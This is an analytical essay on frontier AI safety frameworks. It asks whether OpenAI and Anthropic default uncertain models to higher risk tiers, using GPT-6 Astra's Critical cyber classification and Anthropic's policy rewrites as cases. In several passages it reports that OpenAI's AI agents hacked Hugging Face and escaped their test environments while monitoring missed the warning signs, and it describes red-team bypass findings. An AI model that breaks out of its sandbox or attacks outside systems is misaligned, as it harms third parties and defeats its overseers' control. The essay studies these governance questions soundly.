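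OpenAI has kept the High label for later models in both biology and cybersecurity. Its *GPT-Rosalind-5.5* system card applies the biology label to a model that matched or exceeded the scores of GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had also treated as High. In cybersecurity, Astra later reached a higher threshold. Strong results for later models make it more plausible that the earlier ones were close to the thresholds, but they do not show that ChatGPT agent could have guided a novice in July 2025 or that GPT-5.3-Codex met the cyber threshold in February 2026.

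None of the four appears to have moved back down either. Anthropic had said explicitly that it was still evaluating Opus 4 and might return the model to ASL-2. It had little incentive to finish that evaluation, because the classifiers required only moderate extra computing, the security controls protected the whole company, and Anthropic would have needed both again for its next model.

Anthropic released Opus 4.1 in August 2025, less than three months after Opus 4. The *Claude Opus 4.1 System Card Addendum* lists tests for ruling out ASL-4 first, followed by some additional automated tests for ASL-3. A company with a limited number of biosecurity experts has good reason to use them on the next threshold up. But that leaves open whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3 in the first place, and a study clearing Opus 4 would have had little practical effect once most customers had moved to a model that had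 to be cleared separately.

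## Whether the default holds when safeguards are not ready

When Anthropic and OpenAI moved models into a higher tier between May 2025 and February 2026, they already had most of that tier's safeguards running. A sceptic could infer that developers treat a model as past a threshold only once those safeguards exist, so the default never delays anything.

OpenAI did hold back full API access to GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, but paying customers could use the model from the first day. Because the precaution disrupted the release so little, it doesn't show that the default would hold if it conflicted with a release date.

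### Early preparation or a delayed finding

The harmless reading of the claim is that the developers saw a threshold coming and finished their safeguards in time, as a good framework should make them do. The damaging reading is that they put off concluding that the model had crossed the threshold until the safeguards were ready, and meanwhile kept using or selling it even though it belonged in the higher tier. In both cases, the public sees a new label and working safeguards announced together.

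Dates from inside a company would help show whether it delayed an announcement until its safeguards were ready. If staff recorded serious doubts in March but the company announced them in June, on the day it finished its safeguards, the announcement probably waited. If the company committed to the safeguards before it had any test results, it had no reason to wait. Anthropic says it did this with Claude Opus 4, deciding in advance to protect its next most advanced model whatever the tests showed. However, outsiders usually get such dates only from the company.

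If two models produce similar evidence and the company moves only the one whose safeguards are ready to the higher tier, readiness is probably influencing the classification.

The best test of the default is a case in which worrying results arrive while the safeguards are still missing. OpenAI faced such a case with GPT-6 Astra in August 2026, when OpenAI's framework still specified no safeguards for the Critical tier.

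### The Astra timeline

OpenAI had two reasons to slow down that summer. The first was that its AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, mainly between 8 and 13 July according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its agents were responsible and said so publicly the next day. Astra was not involved. The second reason was Astra's test results, which led OpenAI to conclude on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability.

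| Date (2026) | What OpenAI did | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Late July | Paused research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access | Hugging Face incident |
| After the incident, for two weeks | Paused some frontier training, including some of Astra's | Hugging Face incident |
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical; paused Astra activities that fell short of stricter security controls | Classification |
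| 18 August | Reported that its largest planned reinforcement learning run and many Astra jobs were still on hold | Both |
| 28 August | Restarted the largest run | Both |
| 1 September | Announced that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient for release | Classification |
| 3 September | Released Astra | Classification |

The two-week halt in training is little evidence of whether the default holds. OpenAI later said it paused training in response to the incident, to harden its training infrastructure, but gave no start date. If the halt began by 21 July, when the company admitted responsibility, it ended by about 4 August, before anyone had classified Astra.

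The cause of the hold on the largest run is less clear. The hold lasted until three weeks after the classification, and on 18 August OpenAI said it wanted more evidence of alignment before going ahead. The company cited both the incident and Astra's results as reasons for its wider changes, but it also told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). The run was for future versions of Astra, so the hold did not delay the version OpenAI released in September.

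Similarly, only some of the costs come from Astra's classification. Experts told Fortune that OpenAI had probably used $4 million to $15 million worth of computing to investigate the hack, an expense unrelated to Astra's tier. OpenAI's new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing it covers. OpenAI requires this monitoring for training and tests that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. After 7 August, it extended the requirement to every use of Astra with tools, and the computing added by that extension does result from the classification.

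The classification contributed to the pause on Astra activities that fell short of the new controls, but it was not the only influence. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a member of OpenAI's technical staff who said at a conference earlier that week that the company was already "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". Some of this security work would have happened whatever tier Astra was in.

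OpenAI had not announced a release date for Astra, so outsiders can't tell how much the classification delayed it. The delay can't have been longer than 27 days, the time between 7 August and 3 September, and ordinary preparation would have taken up part of that. But OpenAI said it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and a White House official told Axios that the company had informed the administration of the delay. OpenAI announced its doubt even though the safeguards weren't ready, and work stopped. The claim that developers move a model to a higher tier only when this delays nothing is therefore false for Astra.

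The slowdown is evidence about OpenAI's conduct, not about a default clause, because OpenAI's framework has no default for undetermined models. The framework required the slowdown only if OpenAI forecast that Astra would reach Critical, since doubt alone doesn't trigger the framework's duties during development. Axios said the framework required the slowdown, but the 7 August announcement contained no such forecast.

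### The instruction to halt development

For a model that *is* Critical, OpenAI's framework prescribes halting further development until the company has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. A full default would have applied this instruction to Astra on 7 August. OpenAI instead stopped only the Astra activities that failed its new controls. By 18 August, some of Astra's training and evaluations met the stricter requirements and were running.

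A good argument for the narrower pause is that a complete halt might have stopped the safety training Astra needed, and perhaps also the tests that would show whether it was Critical. OpenAI sensibly moved safety and alignment work into the secure environments first. But the instruction makes no exception for such work. If OpenAI thought the instruction was too blunt to follow when a model might be Critical, the same objection would apply when a model certainly was.

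Once OpenAI made the finding on 1 September, the instruction clearly applied unless the company had already specified a Critical standard. The announcement can be read as setting one. It says safeguards must "robustly prevent" malicious users from developing exploits for unknown flaws in hardened critical systems, and must rapidly detect and contain harmful actions by the model itself. OpenAI then judged that Astra's safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk.

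However, "sufficiently minimise" is also the test for High models. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticised this wording in 2025 because it seemed both necessary and sufficient for any dangerous capability level. If one phrase covers every tier, a company can say it has met the standard for a new tier without deciding what that tier needs. OpenAI's September documents describe what it did for Astra in much more detail than the minimum for the next Critical model.

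OpenAI took substantial precautions. Its *Safety overview* (2026) lists encryption of saved versions of the model, stricter isolation, and an alignment evaluation that a model must pass before internal use. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests designed to trick it into giving cyber help, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Four private red-teaming organisations found no bypass that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious failure, though OpenAI's own automated searches found some, which it then had to fix. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reported that only a small group of testers would get the most advanced cyber features at first. These measures may well have been enough, but OpenAI's leadership made that judgement, on the advice of its Safety Advisory Group, without a Critical standard published before Astra to measure them against.

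### Whether the finding waited for the safeguards

A weaker version of the sceptic's claim still holds. OpenAI announced its doubt before the safeguards were ready but did not announce its finding until afterwards. The largest run restarted on 28 August, once the new requirements were in place. Four days later, OpenAI declared in a single post that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient. If OpenAI had made the finding on 20 August, it would have had to halt development or show that it had already specified a Critical standard. It therefore had a reason to leave Astra undetermined a little longer.

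Taken literally, one press report would support this suspicion, but it probably simplified a more careful statement. Forlini wrote on 18 August that OpenAI had determined that Astra posed a Critical risk, and described the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as treating the threshold as met. That would put the finding two weeks before its announcement. OpenAI's post that day said only that Astra "may" meet the threshold, and Axios reported the same.

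The 25 days between doubt and finding may have an innocent explanation in how the tests were run. According to OpenAI, its experts gave Astra a goal, the target's source code and ordinary research tools, but no ideas of their own. Astra took 29 hours to break into a browser. The experts then found that this build lacked some of the public version's protections, so they had Astra adapt its attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also took control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours. Experts had to supervise these runs and check the results, and they could easily have overstated Astra's abilities had they announced the first browser result immediately.

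Outside evidence was also mixed. The security company Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. A company could honestly have needed three weeks to reach a conclusion from such results. To settle the question, OpenAI would have to publish the date of each successful attack. If the attacks on the browser and operating system had both succeeded by 12 August, the delay would look deliberate.

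The July models are more awkward for OpenAI. GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased system carried out the attack on Hugging Face. In Nolan's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models* (2026), several experts argued that these models appeared to have reached Critical already. Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project pointed out that the attack lasted a weekend and chained together several previously unknown flaws. Nathan Calvin, general counsel at the advocacy group Encode AI, asked whether OpenAI disputed the designation. OpenAI did not answer specific questions about it but promised a technical report.

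This is close to the comparison that would show whether a finding was delayed until safeguards were ready. The models had produced alarming evidence in the real world when OpenAI had no Critical safeguards, and OpenAI did not announce that they had reached the Critical tier or that it was unsure whether they had. Two weeks later, it announced that it was unsure about Astra, based on internal tests.

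OpenAI has a partial defence. Johnson conceded that the threshold was vague. One way to meet it requires exploits "of all severity levels", and the flaws used in July may not have included the most severe kind. On 7 August OpenAI said it had assessed its previous models, naming GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. Later results support this for Sol, which broke one of 22 targets modelled on OpenAI's internal systems, while Astra broke ten. But these results don't cover the unreleased system, which was more capable than Sol. Under a default-to-higher-tier clause, OpenAI would have had to show that this system was below Critical or treat it as Critical. The pause on research runs after the incident may have given much of the same protection, although OpenAI did not attribute the pause to the model's tier.

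Poor monitoring could also explain the silence before the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments. According to Fortune, the activity that led to the breach had begun in May. If a company hasn't noticed a capability, the model stays in the lower tier even though the company isn't waiting for its safeguards to be ready. A clause triggered by the absence of a finding would cover this case, but one triggered by acknowledged doubt would not.

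The July models also reopened the argument over GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had said in February that certain misalignment safeguards applied only to models with long-range autonomy. Johnson replied in July that the model behind the attack plainly had that autonomy, and asked where the safeguards were. By September OpenAI accepted that Astra's cyber capabilities and autonomy required safeguards even for internal use. This episode suggests that readiness can also affect a classification less visibly, because a company can apply the higher label on time but interpret the one missing safeguard as unnecessary.

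### Anthropic's interim measures

Anthropic had a written plan for the same problem. Under version 2.2 of its policy, if a model required ASL-3 and the company couldn't put the safeguards in place immediately, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve interim measures. These had to provide "the same level of assurance" as the ASL-3 standard while being faster or simpler to apply. For example, Anthropic could block all of a model's answers on a dangerous subject until it had a filter that could separate harmful questions from legitimate ones. It could also keep the weights on a small isolated network until it had secured its main systems.

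If no interim measure was good enough, the policy required Anthropic to withdraw the model and replace it with a less capable one, or to delete the weights if the problem was security. Anthropic expected to need these steps rarely.

Critics objected that the provision allowed Anthropic to deploy a model indefinitely without ever meeting the ASL-3 standard. It did not set a deadline or say what would happen if the full standard proved unachievable. Version 1.0 had been stricter in some ways about a deployed model that proved more dangerous than tests had suggested. Under that version, Anthropic would have stopped offering the model to new customers, added the minimum safeguards needed for existing customers, and then published a detailed review and changed its policy to prevent a recurrence.

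As written, the provision is not much of a loophole. If a temporary measure really gives the same assurance as the permanent one, the public loses nothing when it stays in place for years. A total block on virology questions may even be safer than a filter, and the pressure to replace it would come from virologists. Anthropic also promised not to train models of comparable or greater capability until it met the ASL-3 security standard, so it could not have relied on an interim security measure for long without giving up its next model.

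The weakness is that the two officers responsible for deciding whether the measures gave the same assurance would have made that decision when the alternative was to withdraw a product. They had to tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust about the plan but did not need their consent. A deadline of, say, 90 days, with board approval required for any extension, would have met most of the criticism with little added burden.

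Anthropic launched Opus 4 with its ASL-3 protections already working, so that release did not test the provision. OpenAI's handling of Astra in August was closer to a test. OpenAI restricted some activities and let others continue under temporary controls while it finished the permanent ones, but it had no written rule on how good the temporary controls had to be.

### Tiers that Anthropic had not specified

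Interim measures work only if there is a standard to compare them with. Anthropic had a standard for ASL-3 but never specified one for ASL-4, so no interim measure could have given "the same level of assurance" there. Its default had the same gap as OpenAI's Critical tier. OpenAI had to improvise when it reached its unspecified tier, while Anthropic rewrote its policy before it had declared that any model needed ASL-4.

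The rewrite, version 3.0, splits the old commitment into cases that depend on competitors. Anthropic promises to delay if it has a clear lead in automating AI research. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at or near that level can make a strong case for safety, it also promises to delay until its own protections match or exceed theirs. If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but won't necessarily delay.

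The promises to delay could be expensive, and they show that Anthropic did not simply abandon the idea of stopping. But they apply only when Anthropic has good evidence about other companies, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether they apply. Neither promise applies in the situation Anthropic is most likely to face, where several companies are close together and some of them are careless or secretive.

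Version 3.0 replaces the unspecified tiers with a required Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists the company's goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic describes the goals as ambitious but achievable, and says that they are "not hard commitments". It will grade its own progress in public and will try not to weaken a goal just because it is failing to meet it. A company can carry out such a plan, whereas it could not carry out a promise to apply ASL-4. But if the work is unfinished when a dangerous model is ready, the Roadmap requires Anthropic only to give itself a poor grade, not to delay the model.

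Anthropic kept the default while the next tier required filters and security controls that the company could build, and dropped it before the next tier could stop the company's work. Google DeepMind had made a similar but smaller change when it removed its clause on deceptive alignment before writing the safeguards the clause required. This order of events fits the suspicion that companies keep the default only while they can meet it without stopping work, but it also fits Anthropic's own explanation that it had promised something no company could deliver alone.

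### Whether a costly default would survive

Defenders of Anthropic's rewrite can argue that if a default is too burdensome to follow, companies will rewrite it as soon as it matters, so it protects no one and leads the public to distrust such promises. On this view, the company should promise only what it will do.

The worked example shows when following the default stops being worthwhile. There the safeguards cost 1 unit and prevented 100 units of expected harm from a dangerous model. Suppose the safeguards aren't ready, each week of waiting costs the developer 5 units, and the only alternative is to release the model without them. A four-week wait brings the total cost to 21 units, so waiting is worthwhile if the chance that the model is past the threshold exceeds 21%. That holds for the flagged model, at 31%, but not for the one with a clean result, at 2.7%. If the safeguards would take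 20 weeks, the total cost is 101 units, and waiting isn't worthwhile even for a model that is certainly dangerous.

A developer often has options between these extremes. It can release a model to a few vetted customers, or with a dangerous capability blocked, and so avoid some of the losses from waiting. OpenAI did both with Astra's cyber features.

Astra shows that a company will sometimes accept a wait of a few weeks. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, called the pause a positive sign. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports her argument that pacing means labs giving themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety bars. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that the length and robustness of such efforts would depend on market pressures and on how hard it is to verify alignment internally. He also thought that OpenAI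 would have lost more researchers without a pause.

OpenAI seems to doubt that it could keep pausing alone. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a company post, OpenAI said its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage. It proposed shared thresholds at which every developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before going further, but did not specify what the thresholds should be.

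The argument that a company will drop a default it cannot readily meet is persuasive when the higher tier would take months or years to reach, but weak when it would take weeks. The argument also leaves out the scrutiny that a rewrite brings. When Anthropic dropped its default, it had to publish the new text and its reasons, and critics could compare the versions. A company that had only promised to use its judgement could have made the same decision without anyone noticing.

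### Specifying safeguards one tier ahead

One remedy is to require a developer to publish the safeguards for the next tier before it places any model in the tier below. Under this rule, OpenAI would have needed a Critical standard for cyberattack by 5 February 2026, when it first treated a model as High in that area, six months before it had doubts about Astra. Anthropic would have had to specify ASL-4 before it released Opus 4 in May 2025.

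Less than two months before Opus 4 came out, Anthropic dropped its promise to define the next level's tests in advance, but tests alone would not have been enough. OpenAI had a description of its Critical level and ways of testing for it, but had left the safeguards for later.

OpenAI is now doing some of this work for biology. In September 2026 it said it was beginning to prepare for models that reach its Critical biological threshold, which concerns experts developing novel threats. It was writing four detailed scenarios, had held a two-day workshop with 25 scientific and biosecurity leaders, and was expanding its list of possible safeguards. It also introduced new tests with provisional warning levels. On predicting which altered virus shells would assemble properly, Astra scored 0.528, below the warning level of 0.600. On predicting which bat coronaviruses could enter which animals' cells,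 it scored at most 0.45, below the warning level of 0.75. If those levels are about right, OpenAI has some time left, though perhaps not much on the first test. OpenAI had already been treating models as High in biology for more than a year, so a one-tier-ahead rule would have required it to finish this work before July 2025.

Anthropic objects that fixed lists of controls for future models are too rigid, because nobody knows which measures will work against systems that don't exist yet. This is a fair criticism of lists, but a developer could instead specify which attackers the safeguards must withstand and what evidence would show that they do, then choose the controls later. Version 3.0 comes close to this in its recommendations for the industry, but Anthropic doesn't promise to meet them on its own. OpenAI promised to stop but hadn't written the standard. An effective rule would need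 both a standard and a promise to follow it.

Writing a standard is also much quicker than building what it describes. The highest levels of security would take years to build, so a developer would need to publish a construction schedule with the standard and slow its training if the schedule slipped. The developer would then make many small decisions to slow down, well before it had a dangerous model and a release date two weeks away.
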